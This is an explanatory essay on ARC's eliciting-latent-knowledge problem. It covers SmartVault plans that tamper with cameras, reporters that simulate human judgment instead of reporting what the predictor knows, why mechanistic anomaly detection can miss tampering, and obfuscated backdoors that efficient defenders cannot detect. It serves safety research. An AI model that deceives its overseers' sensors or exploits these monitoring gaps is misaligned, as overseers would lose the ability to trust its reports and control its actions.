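# Undetected sensor tampering as a limit of eliciting latent knowledge

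## The SmartVault and what eliciting latent knowledge asks for

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to answer questions honestly with what it knows, even when people cannot check the answers. The knowledge is latent because the system uses it internally but does not include it in its ordinary output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, posed the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses sensor tampering as its motivating example, in which a plan leads to cameras showing a good outcome that has not happened. A solution to ELK would get the system to report such tampering whenever it knows of it. But the system can only report what it knows, so tampering it does not detect would go unreported even under a perfect solution.

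### How the vault picks a plan

The SmartVault is an imaginary building designed to protect a diamond. It has a great many sensors and actuators, which can work together in complicated ways to stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system controls them.

The core of that system is the predictor, a machine-learning model. It takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate plan, which is a sequence of actions for the actuators, and outputs a video of what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. People then judge the video. Many plans are far too complicated for them to follow, but they can see whether a diamond is on its pedestal at the end. Another model learns to imitate these judgments. The planner, a search procedure, then goes through candidate plans and picks the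 one whose predicted video gets the best rating. In the simplest version, it tries every plan.

This lets the owner use plans that no person could have devised. But people rate only the predicted video, which leaves out whatever the camera does not record. Suppose a robber is on the way. Under one plan, a trapdoor opens beneath the robber and the diamond stays where it is. Under another, a long series of obscure actions ends with a picture of the diamond hanging in front of the camera while the robber walks off with the real one. Both predicted videos end with what looks like a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate both highly. If the trapdoor works nine times in ten and the picture looks right every time, the picture plan scores higher on the only measure the planner has. A convincing fake on the pedestal would work equally well. The search returns whichever plan has the best-looking predicted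 video, so this can happen even if the AI doesn't want the diamond or wish its owner harm.

More cameras would make such plans harder to find, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on cameras, so they turn to the predictor instead.

### Adding a reporter

The predictor seems to contain the missing information. In the plan with the picture, the forecast still shows the diamond after the robber has taken it, which is correct only because the picture covers the lens. A predictor that accounted for the theft but not the picture would have forecast an empty pedestal. Intuitively, then, the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and Christiano and colleagues propose asking it.

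They picture the predictor working in two stages. It first works out what is happening in the vault, then turns the result into a video. The reporter is an added part of the model that branches off after the first stage. It answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using the same internal computation that the video comes from. One honest "no" is enough for people to reject a plan, without learning how the theft would work or anything else about the predictor's view of the situation. The planner could still search as widely as before, but plans that fool the camera would no longer rank highest.

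The reporter has to learn from examples how to answer questions, and people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The obvious approach is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is crude enough for people to notice, and then train the reporter on questions about those episodes. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions well will also answer the hard ones honestly.

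### The direct translator and the human simulator

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to do. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which probabilities depend on which. The two nets can have different variables. A person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

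A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. Here it searches the points in space for the one that holds the diamond, then checks which of the person's categories that location falls under. Its answer expresses the predictor's representation of the situation in human terms, and this is the reporter that ELK aims for. A human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed. It uses only the footage, the plan and the predicted video, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

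A robber could tamper with the camera so that the footage shows the vault stopping the robbery, then leave with the diamond. The predictor's variables would place the diamond in the robber's pack, and the direct translator would report that. The human simulator would report that the diamond is inside the vault, because a person who had watched the video would think so. ARC's *ELK prize results*, a later account of proposals for solving the problem, illustrates the same contrast with one world in which the diamond is safe and another in which someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The camera shows the same thing in both worlds, so the human simulator must give the same answers in both. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying standards of oversight, still introduces ELK through the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator".

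Training may fail to separate the two reporters. When people label an example correctly, their belief matches the truth, so both reporters give the same answer and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If people mislabel an example, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved results of this kind in a formal model. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then every sufficiently capable system the training produces is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce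 one. The second result shows only a risk, and it does not rule out methods that favour honest systems, for instance by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### What counts as a solution

ARC aims to get the direct translator, but its formal goal does not mention it. The goal is instead about the model's answers, because nobody can say in general what a correct mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's would look like. ARC named learning this mapping as the core difficulty when it announced the report. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered up to $50,000 for promising training strategies, states the goal informally as having models honestly answer "straightforward" questions where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

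The exact version starts from an ordinary model trained for some task, such as predicting video, with no attention to honesty. A proposed solution must supply a modified design that can also answer questions in natural language, and a way of training it that takes about as much computation as training the original. The resulting model must run about as fast as the ordinary one and do about as well at the original task when it isn't answering questions, because a safe system that was much slower or weaker would lose out to unsafe ones. Most importantly, given a question Q, the model must produce an answer A that, in the words of Christiano and colleagues, "it does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer A′".

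This demand rules out only one kind of failure, in which the model gives one answer while clearly knowing a better one. It does not require A to be true, or even to be the best answer available.

The word "unambiguously" also removes many hard cases. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original is clearly robbery, and if the model's latent knowledge includes the swap, it must not answer that the diamond is still there. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, and the condition does not settle how the model should answer. The model also does not have to explain things for which people have no concepts. If tiny machines in Bob's brain tip him towards "7" when he picks a random number, "chance" is an acceptable explanation, since the person asking had no other explanation in mind. If such machines have replaced Bob's memory and make him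 say that Paris is the capital of France, answering that he learned it in school is plainly wrong. The model may leave the real mechanism unclear, but it must not affirm the normal explanation when that explanation is false.

### What it takes for a model to know

The condition depends heavily on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues do not define. They do not expect to have a formal definition until someone solves the problem, and until then they leave each case to human judgment. They do give a list of informal criteria. When a model meets all of them and still gives the worse answer, they take this as compelling evidence that it knew the better one.

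Some of the criteria keep the question fair by requiring that it is about something definite in the world, that its two answers differ widely, and that the model understands how people use the words. The others concern the link between the fact and the model, and are easiest to follow using the example of the picture in front of the lens.

First, the fact must have observable effects that people roughly understand. A covered lens qualifies because it changes what the camera shows. Second, the fact must affect the loss that the model is trained to reduce. The predictor's loss depends on how well it forecasts footage, and after the robber has taken the diamond, the best forecast is a diamond if something covers the lens and an empty pedestal if nothing does. Third, some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with the fact, and that correlation must be part of why the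 model achieves a low loss. An internal quantity that correlates with covered lenses but plays no part in the forecasts would not count.

The last criterion applies to the particular case. The model's output must score much better in the real world than it would have if the other answer had been right, and it must do so because of that same feature. A predictor could handle covered lenses very well in general and still miss this one. It would then fail the criterion, and its reporter would not be withholding knowledge by failing to mention the covered lens.

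A model that meets all the criteria very probably knows the fact in question, but a model that fails some of them may also know it, in a way the criteria do not capture. This makes the criteria less useful for establishing that a model did not know something. Christiano and colleagues also have no method for checking whether an arbitrary model meets them. These limits matter little for their own purpose, which is to show that proposed training methods fail, because so far they have always found failures in which hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew better.

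### Honesty without a guarantee of truth

Friedl and colleagues draw the line between honesty and truth more sharply, at the price of some simplification. They represent the world as a set of variables with causal links between them, and they give the AI its own, possibly mistaken, model of those links. Let Y be the variable in question and y the AI's answer. The answer is truthful if Y really does equal y. It is honest if y is the most probable value by the AI's own lights, that is, if

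Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes)

for every alternative value ŷ, where the probabilities come from the AI's model of the world and not from the world itself. This is a little stricter than ARC's condition, since it calls for the AI's best guess even when two answers are nearly tied. It also takes for granted that people and the AI use the same variables, which sets aside the translation problem that ARC regards as central.

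Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. In one version, the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, and the referee repeats their call on an occasion when they are wrong. His ruling is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. In another version, the linesmen are always right, but the referee wrongly believes they have taken bribes and overrules them. His ruling is again honest but false, although this time he had all the information he needed and misread it. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide when the AI's observations are enough to single out the right answer and the AI is capable enough to draw the right conclusion from them.

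ELK guarantees neither of these for the SmartVault, because it requires an AI to be honest about what it knows but doesn't ensure that the AI knows enough. The footage and the plan may not determine whether a theft will take place, or they may determine it but the predictor misreads them. If the predictor takes the diamond to be safe, then "yes, it is still on the pedestal" is the honest answer. A direct translator will give that answer and fully meet ARC's condition even if the pedestal is empty.

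## Tampering that the AI itself does not notice

Christiano and colleagues accept that an honest reporter can be wrong about a theft. They never discuss this on its own, but it comes up several times while they work on other problems.

### Where ARC concedes the limit

One way to collect better training data is to have a trusted person operate the vault's actuators, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the episode, since this person knows what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that someone could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one. The observers think of three others, see no sign that anyone has exploited those, and conclude that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this episode wrong, while a direct translator should get it right if the predictor has detected the flaw. But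 Christiano and colleagues note that the operator may sometimes think of something that fools even the AI. The direct translator then also answers wrongly, and training penalises it even though it accurately reported what the predictor believed.

Episodes like this don't help separate honest reporters from dishonest ones. A reporter could ignore the predictor's own concepts and reason as well as it can with human ones. Because a person devised the trick, human concepts are enough to describe it, and this reporter can work it out whenever the predictor can. It goes wrong only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and the direct translator goes wrong in those cases too. The operator's labels therefore don't favor the direct translator in training.

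Encryption raises a different difficulty, because the AI may have all the relevant data and still be unable to interpret them. Christiano and colleagues mention this while asking whether a limit on computing time would favour honest reporters. Decrypting a message can be prohibitively hard, so both the direct translator and the human simulator might be unable to answer a question that depends on the message. For instance, a thief might hide a device in the vault's camera and control it by showing encrypted text on a screen in the room. The footage would record every character, but the predictor could not distinguish an order to replay old footage from a harmless string of symbols.

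### Events that people cannot ask about

Christiano and colleagues admit this limit most bluntly in an appendix on subtle manipulation, which is mainly about another limit of ELK. They imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes a great deal of time to making them. An AI might understand exactly how the advertisement did this, but the person has no concept of the mechanism, so they cannot ask about it, and nothing in the intervening years looks wrong.

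ARC's narrow form of ELK does not cover cases where the AI does not notice the tampering, because the AI may attribute them to chance. Narrow ELK must still distinguish people who are safe for reasons they can't understand from people who are dead but look safe on camera.

Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with manipulation by comparing the versions of a person that would result from seeing different advertisements, where the person had no strong preference beforehand about which to see. If nearly all of these versions would dislike a world devoted to paperclips, the one that likes it is suspect, even if nobody understands what happened. For this to work, the AI has to reason about what the marketer might do. They write that an AI "completely oblivious to the possibility of an adversary" cannot defend anyone. They think it more likely that an AI could reason about an adversary in general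 terms but not work through the adversary's particular options. They consider it plausible but far from certain that this would be enough.

When the AI misses a theft, people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone and can easily ask about it, but the AI doesn't have the answer. The advertisement poses a different problem, because people don't know what to ask even though the AI may have the answer. A more ambitious version of ELK that could explain unfamiliar concepts might eventually deal with the advertisement, but it wouldn't help with the missed theft.

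According to an answer to the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train AI systems to propose actions that people like. If people knew everything the AI knew, they could rate its proposals themselves. ELK is for cases where the AI understands something that people do not, so it does not apply to the missed theft, which the AI did not notice either.

### What a correct forecast proves

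This would matter little if a predictor would almost always notice tampering that works. The argument about the picture in front of the lens supports that view, since a predictor that didn't know about the picture could not have forecast the footage. Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the human operator who exploits a software flaw. They argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts that everything will look fine, it must have identified the flaw, but they add that this argument has subtleties they leave aside.

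The argument works if the predictor would have predicted a different video without the tampering. In the picture case, it predicts that the robber will leave with the diamond, so something in its computation must explain why the diamond still appears in the predicted video, and an honest reporter can use that.

Suppose the predictor expects the robbery to fail, so it forecasts that the camera will show the diamond on the pedestal. But the robber gets in by a route the predictor has overlooked, takes the diamond, and leaves the camera replaying an old recording. Although the forecast is correct, the predictor has no representation of the tampering, so its honest reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

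Christiano and colleagues put the claim more carefully when they describe the predictor as a Bayes net, saying that if it forecasts a diamond *because* the robber is going to tamper with the camera, its variables must reflect the tampering. This is right, but the video alone does not show why the predictor forecast a diamond. Their criteria for knowledge include the missing condition, since they ask whether the forecast succeeds because of a feature of the computation that tracks the fact in question. Their definition of success therefore already allows for the robber's replayed recording, though their intuitive argument does not cover it.

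The argument still covers much tampering, because people are often easier to fool than a predictor. A picture in front of the lens might fool someone who glances at the video but lack the shifting reflections of a real diamond. A predictor that expected a real diamond would get those details wrong, so one that gets them right has probably taken the picture into account. The argument fails for fakes that match the real scene in every detail the predictor predicts, such as a replay of suitable old footage or a substitute gem that looks the same to the camera.

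A predictor may also know about the tampering and lose track of the diamond. *Is ELK enough?*, a later essay on ARC's problem, considers plans that permanently take over the sensors, which it calls "going into the matrix". People would still want the reporter to tell them if someone stole the diamond after the takeover. But the diamond's location would no longer affect the footage, so a predictor that has learned only to forecast the sensors would gain nothing by tracking it. The essay argues that some plausible and competent predictors would therefore stop doing so, and that a direct translator would then say the diamond is still there under every such plan. Asking only about the diamond would let these plans through. People might still discover the danger by asking whether the sensors are showing the real room, since the predictor presumably has to represent the takeover to forecast the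 footage.

### Two predictors that misunderstand a plan

An example that Christiano and colleagues use for another purpose can help put numbers on a forecast that is right for the wrong reason. Some of the vault's plans have a property, X, that looks harmless. For example, a plan with X might repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and be the first step towards corrupting the camera. People can notice X but don't see why it matters. In the original example, the predictor's model includes the link between X and tampering, and the aim is to catch human simulators by looking for odd correlations in their answers.

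Suppose instead that the predictor misunderstands X, and a plan with X actually leads to tampering 49 per cent of the time and to real safety 1 per cent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the two never happen together, although Christiano and colleagues allow that they can. The diamond then looks safe in 50 per cent of cases, and it is gone in 98 per cent of those (49 out of 50).

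Predictor A treats X as irrelevant and assigns a 1 per cent chance each to tampering and real safety. Predictor B has learned that X often precedes a good picture, but it models X as helping to protect the diamond.

| Given a plan with X | Truth | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| Real safety | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Diamond looks safe | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Tampering, if the diamond looks safe | 98% | 50% | 2% |

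Predictor A assigns a 2 per cent probability to a good-looking outcome, but one occurs 50 per cent of the time. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its loss averages about 2.8 bits per case, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that gives the correct 50 per cent. With enough such cases, training will correct the forecast.

Predictor B already gives the correct 50 per cent, so it has the same loss as a predictor that models X perfectly, and training on these cases does not correct it. If people see a predicted video in which the diamond looks safe and ask about tampering, B's honest reporter puts the chance at 2 per cent when it is 98 per cent. A better reporter would not help, because this one already reports B's estimate faithfully and the mistake is in the predictor.

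Training may even turn A into B. The footage shows that good-looking outcomes are 48 percentage points more common than A predicted, but not how much of the increase comes from tampering and how much from real safety. Any split between the two that adds up to 50 per cent fits the footage equally well. Before this training, A's reporter would at least report an even chance that a good-looking outcome is fake. Training improves A's forecasts but may make the reporter's warnings worse.

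The division the predictor adopts depends on what else it has learned. If its training data included other cases where corrupted memory produced garbled pictures, it may learn what X does. It may also learn from fakes that fail, such as one Christiano and colleagues describe, in which a robber puts up a fake screen that rips after the theft. If such failures happened often enough, B would make bad forecasts and training would correct it. B's mistake is stable only while it cannot distinguish the fake footage from the genuine footage.

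### How many bad plans get through

The effect on the vault depends on which plans are available. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the predictor finds 210 plans after which the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal. Of these, 100 protect the diamond, 100 tamper with the camera in ways the predictor notices, and 10 tamper with it in ways the predictor doesn't notice.

If the vault picks at random from the plans that look good, its chance of picking a bad one without ELK is 52 per cent, because 110 of the 210 plans lose the diamond. With perfect ELK, the reporter exposes the 100 plans whose tampering the predictor detects. That leaves 110 plans, of which 10 are bad, so the chance falls to 9 per cent.

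Suppose the thieves are so skilled that only one plan protects the diamond, and the other numbers stay the same. Without ELK, 110 of the 111 plans (99 per cent) are bad. Perfect ELK again removes the 100 plans with noticeable tampering, but 10 of the remaining 11 are bad, so the vault still loses the diamond 91 per cent of the time.

If G plans protect the diamond and U plans tamper unnoticed, a plan chosen at random from those that pass a perfect ELK reporter is bad with probability U/(G + U). This probability does not depend on how many bad plans the reporter has exposed, so it could catch thousands of tampering attempts and still leave the owner with poor odds of choosing a plan that works. The harder the diamond is to protect, the smaller G is likely to be, and U need not shrink with it.

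### The vault's own plans and outside thieves

A real planner takes the plan with the highest rating rather than picking at random, so the 9 per cent in the illustration could become anything from 0 to 100. Suppose that ELK works perfectly and the planner ranks plans by the probability the predictor assigns to the diamond being safe. The predictor correctly gives the trapdoor 90 per cent. It gives another plan 99 per cent because it models the plan's effects incorrectly, and the planner picks that plan, which loses the diamond but leaves the camera image looking good. A wider search gives such errors more chances to reach the top of the ranking.

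Such plans are probably rare, however, because many details have to be right for a fake to fool the camera. If the predictor mistakes tampering for protection, the planner chooses the details that seem to protect the diamond best, and these will seldom be the ones that make a fake convincing. Most plans based on this mistake would fail, and the camera would show an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that a human operator who exploited a flaw that depended on physics no human understands would probably have found it by chance.

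Predictor B is an exception, because it has learned from experience that X works without learning why. In the original example, the vault stops the robber in about 1 per cent of cases overall, but B predicts a 49 per cent chance of this for a plan with X. A planner that relies on B will therefore strongly prefer plans with X, even with a perfectly honest reporter and even though X does not make the diamond safer. This doesn't require much luck, but X must have corrupted the camera often enough for B to learn the pattern, and nobody can have corrected B's explanation.

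Parts of the system other than the predictor may also have relevant knowledge. Christiano and colleagues say that a more interesting system might use learned models to guide its search instead of trying every plan, and that they would want ELK for each of those models too. Such a model might come to favour plans that tamper with the camera because of something the predictor does not represent. A reporter attached only to the predictor would then miss knowledge held elsewhere in the system.

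An outside thief can deliberately tamper with the sensors without the AI noticing. Christiano and colleagues observe that a fake scene usually looks normal only because someone has worked to make it so. For example, moving pictures that replace real people could show almost anything, and will show people going about their ordinary business only if someone designs them to. When the vault's own planner selects a fake for its appearance, it relies on the predictor to forecast how the fake will look, so the predictor is a sensible place to look for evidence of tampering. But a thief can prepare a fake without using the vault's predictor, which may then have no information about it.

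The thief can also choose a fake that will fool the predictor. With a copy of the system, a thief could test break-in plans until one led the predictor to forecast a failed robbery and the honest reporter to say that the diamond was safe. The share of all possible plans that would fool the predictor is then a poor measure of the danger, since the thief is searching for those plans and needs only one.

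An AI that understood this much about thieves, but not what any particular thief would do, could honestly report that someone might fool the camera in a way the AI had not thought of. That would be better than a confident assurance that the diamond was safe. But if the AI had no idea which plans were most vulnerable to such tampering, it would have to give much the same warning about all of them, which would do little to help people choose between them.

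## When no efficient test separates tampering from success

A predictor that misunderstands tampering makes mistakes, and some of them may show up as bad forecasts that training can correct. Christiano describes a harder case in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a follow-up to the original ELK report. In this case, the predictor has learned laws that correctly forecast the footage, both for plans that protect the diamond and for plans that tamper with the cameras. The planner can then find tampering plans reliably, whereas it would need luck if the predictor were mistaken. But no efficient computation can tell the two kinds of plan apart. "Efficient" roughly means that the running time does not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger.

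Christiano does not claim that such predictors exist. He uses an example from number theory to show what one might be like.

### The Fermat test and the number 561

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a large number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a, written aⁿ = a (mod n). Every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3.

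A few composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, take any prime p that does not divide a. A theorem of Fermat's guarantees that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponent p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of these primes, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0. Either way, 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, so 561 does too.

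Christiano gives the general condition as p − 1 dividing n − 1 for every prime p that divides n, but n must also have no repeated prime factors. For example, 9 meets his condition, since its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but it fails the test because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 9.

Primes and Carmichael numbers meet the condition for different reasons. A prime's only prime divisor is itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are equal. For the Carmichael number 561, three separate divisibility conditions happen to hold. Christiano treats these as two distinct mechanisms behind the same result.

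### A search that returns impostors

There are only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a number picked at random from the numbers in that range that pass the Fermat test for every a is prime 99.4 per cent of the time. For most purposes, someone could treat "passes the Fermat test" as the meaning of "prime" and rarely be wrong.

If the number must also be a multiple of 7, the only prime that qualifies is 7, but four of the Carmichael numbers also qualify: 1,729, 2,821, 6,601 and 8,911. A random number that meets both requirements is therefore a Carmichael number four times out of five. This happens because the extra requirement removes nearly all the primes, not because the test has become less accurate.

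In the SmartVault, passing the test corresponds to a predicted video in which the diamond looks safe. Primes correspond to plans that keep the diamond safe, and Carmichael numbers to plans that tamper with the cameras. The extra requirement could be that the plan must work against a thief so skilled that hardly any real defence would stop them. Even if tampering were so rare among ordinary plans that it never occurred in training, a search under this requirement could return it most of the time.

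The analogy is imperfect because anyone can see that a large multiple of 7 is not prime. In the case that worries Christiano, neither people nor the AI has such a shortcut.

### A better test that training might not find

The Miller-Rabin test can remove the ambiguity for prime numbers. If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 give 1 when squared modulo n. A composite number with several different odd prime factors has additional square roots of 1, and finding one of them proves that the number is not prime.

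The test starts from aⁿ⁻¹ and repeatedly halves the exponent. With n = 561 and a = 2, it gives:

| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

Modulo 561, 2¹⁴⁰ is 67 and its square, 2²⁸⁰, is 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 other than 1 and 560. A prime modulus allows no such root, so 561 is composite. For any odd composite number, a randomly chosen base a shows that the number is composite with reasonably high probability, and repeating the test with new bases makes a mistake very unlikely.

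The Miller-Rabin test efficiently separates primes from Carmichael numbers, but an AI that had learned the Fermat test might not be able to find it. Christiano knows of no automatic way to derive it from the Fermat test. Miller-Rabin is also somewhat more complicated, so it may be much harder to learn from scratch. People knew the Fermat test long before they found a good way to rule out Carmichael numbers, in the 1970s. An automatic method that used no facts about numbers would have to make that discovery itself, which Christiano calls "a tall order".

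He would find it encouraging if the stronger test could be described as a small change to the weaker one. For instance, a short instruction might specify which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. If the instruction took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, learning the stronger test might be about as easy as learning the weaker one. He thinks this is plausible for another test, a randomised version of the AKS primality test, which applies a similar check to polynomials. Even then, training might find one test more easily than the other.

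### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center's main hope for this problem is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). The method checks whether a model reaches a prediction in the same way as it did on trusted examples. People first collect cases in which the diamond looks safe and is safe. They then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, of why it forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the predictor also forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies.

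The usual explanation might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but now because the robber made the fake to reflect light in the same way. If the predictor's computation includes the swap, the usual explanation no longer applies, and the detector flags the plan. Nobody has to label examples of tampering or translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

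A diamond may look safe for many reasons, and nobody knows in advance which of them are bad. ARC proposes choosing a threshold ε larger than the share of trusted examples that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of those examples might then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector rejects any plan that makes the diamond look safe for a reason missing from at least one of these sets.

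Suppose that, among cases where the diamond looks safe, nobody tried to steal it in 99.5 per cent, the vault stopped a thief in 0.4 per cent, and someone tampered with the sensors in 0.1 per cent. If ε is 0.2 per cent, the detector can leave out tampering but not the successful defences, so it rejects only tampering. If ε is 1 per cent, it can leave out both, so it also rejects plans that would really stop a thief. If the trusted examples contain no attempted thefts at all, any new defence may look as abnormal as tampering. To address this, ARC suggests using several sensors and looking for the event that explains why they agree, but it has not worked this out in detail.

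The detector can also miss tampering altogether. It checks for unusual processing inside the model, and ARC notes that a model "might behave normally even on outliers". If the predictor misclassifies tampering as protection, it predicts that the camera will show a diamond for the usual reason, which is that the plan keeps the diamond safe. The same explanation holds when the predictor fails to detect the tampering, as with the robber's replayed recording. In both cases the detector works correctly but misses the tampering, because the predictor's processing is normal.

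When the mechanisms are indistinguishable, checking the explanation may be too hard. The Fermat test does the same kind of repeated multiplication on the composite number 561 as on the prime 563, and never computes the factors of either. A number usually passes because it is prime. To check whether this explanation applies to a new number, a detector would need to know whether the number is prime, which is what it was meant to find out.

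### Why other methods would fail too

Christiano argues that the lack of an efficient test would be just as serious for most other approaches. The training methods in the original ELK report try to reward honest answers, so that training will favour a direct translator over a human simulator. But if no efficient way to recognise tampering exists, or if training can't find one, these rewards achieve nothing. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation works, could help people find a test that they didn't know how to train for, but only if one exists.

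Debate and amplification, in which AI systems help people judge questions they couldn't judge alone, also face a problem if the best way to plan relies on an opaque predictor. People would then have to choose between that predictor and a weaker one they could understand. Christiano notes that choosing the weaker one might produce an AI that is safe but uncompetitive.

It is less clear whether ELK depends on the general problem. In a forum exchange, a reader asked whether a model could learn to recognise tampering through ordinary training without a solution to this problem, if ELK could be solved without one. The reply was that the problem is part of ARC's current approach to ELK, and that another approach might avoid it. This is compatible with Christiano's argument. ELK requires a method that separates tampering from real success, not one that separates every pair of mechanisms. But if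 no method can efficiently separate tampering from real success, no honest reporter can either.

ARC's preferred answer would be a general theorem that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. Christiano put the chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering at perhaps 20 per cent. In its favour, he had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient way to separate them. His closest candidate, the Fermat test, fails because better primality tests exist.

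He gave more weight to the reasons for doubt. A claim about every possible computation would have consequences across number theory, physics and machine learning, and few claims that broad turn out to be true. Counterexamples are also hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". And some calculations depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. For instance, a determinant, a single number computed from a table of numbers, can show that all the members of two groups can be paired up without showing who should go with whom.

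Tampering could be easy to recognise even if the general theorem is false, because it has features that Carmichael numbers lack. The other 80 per cent is therefore not the chance that tampering is undetectable. Christiano points out that being prime has little internal structure, whereas an AI that understands a physical scene presumably represents its parts and how they interact. He finds it very strange to imagine an AI that forecasts human faces in great detail but has only a weak grasp of whether any people are there.

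### Whether ignorance excuses the failure

If the predictor cannot distinguish tampering from success, an honest reporter has no better answer to give. The reporter therefore meets ARC's condition for solving ELK, which rules out only answers that are unambiguously worse given the model's knowledge. Christiano accepts that someone could call the result "not an alignment failure", or at least not a failure of ELK. But he thinks researchers should try to prevent it, because people would still face a competent AI whose creative plans took power away from them.

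He also worries that excusing an AI for what it does not know, while nobody can define knowledge, would encourage "sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand". With a clear definition, he could imagine excusing some failures. For example, he would not call it an alignment failure if an AI set off a nuclear war just as a person of equal ability might have done.

One commenter on the post argued that the problem is simply a lack of capability. The commenter said that no AI could learn about sensor interference by thieves if it has never left a trace in the training data, and that the remedy is to catch the thieves and train on the new cases. Christiano replied that he was worried about tampering whose results the AI predicts using the same laws it uses for everything else. He was not worried about interference the AI can't predict, because the planner can't deliberately select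 plans that depend on it.

This reply answers the objection for the vault's own plans, but not for outside thieves, who can exploit what the AI cannot predict. More capability might still help, but ordinary training might not provide it, because training rewards better forecasts of the footage, and in Christiano's case those forecasts are already right.

Another commenter asked whether people are making a coherent request if they, too, cannot distinguish the two outcomes. The Fermat example suggests that such a request can be coherent. The question of whether 561 is prime has a definite answer even if someone has no quick way to find it, and so does the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault.

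### What later work has shown

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a related, exactly defined problem. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's output on that trigger and on at most a small share ε of inputs. A defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

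With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small enough for the kind of function involved. With limited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the kind of function. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only needs to count the questions an input passes through. A change that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of a long branch, so an unusually long path is suspicious. For general circuits of reasonable size, the paper proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

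The attacker wins by obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code to hide how it works. The altered function returns a stored exception on the trigger and calculates the answer on other inputs. These mechanisms are clearly different, yet no efficient defender can tell them apart. The result therefore comes close to the counterexample that Christiano had been missing. But Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although it might produce models that are obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender with the secret key used to build the function could also spot the trigger easily, and the researchers suggest that access to a model's whole training process might similarly make detection possible.

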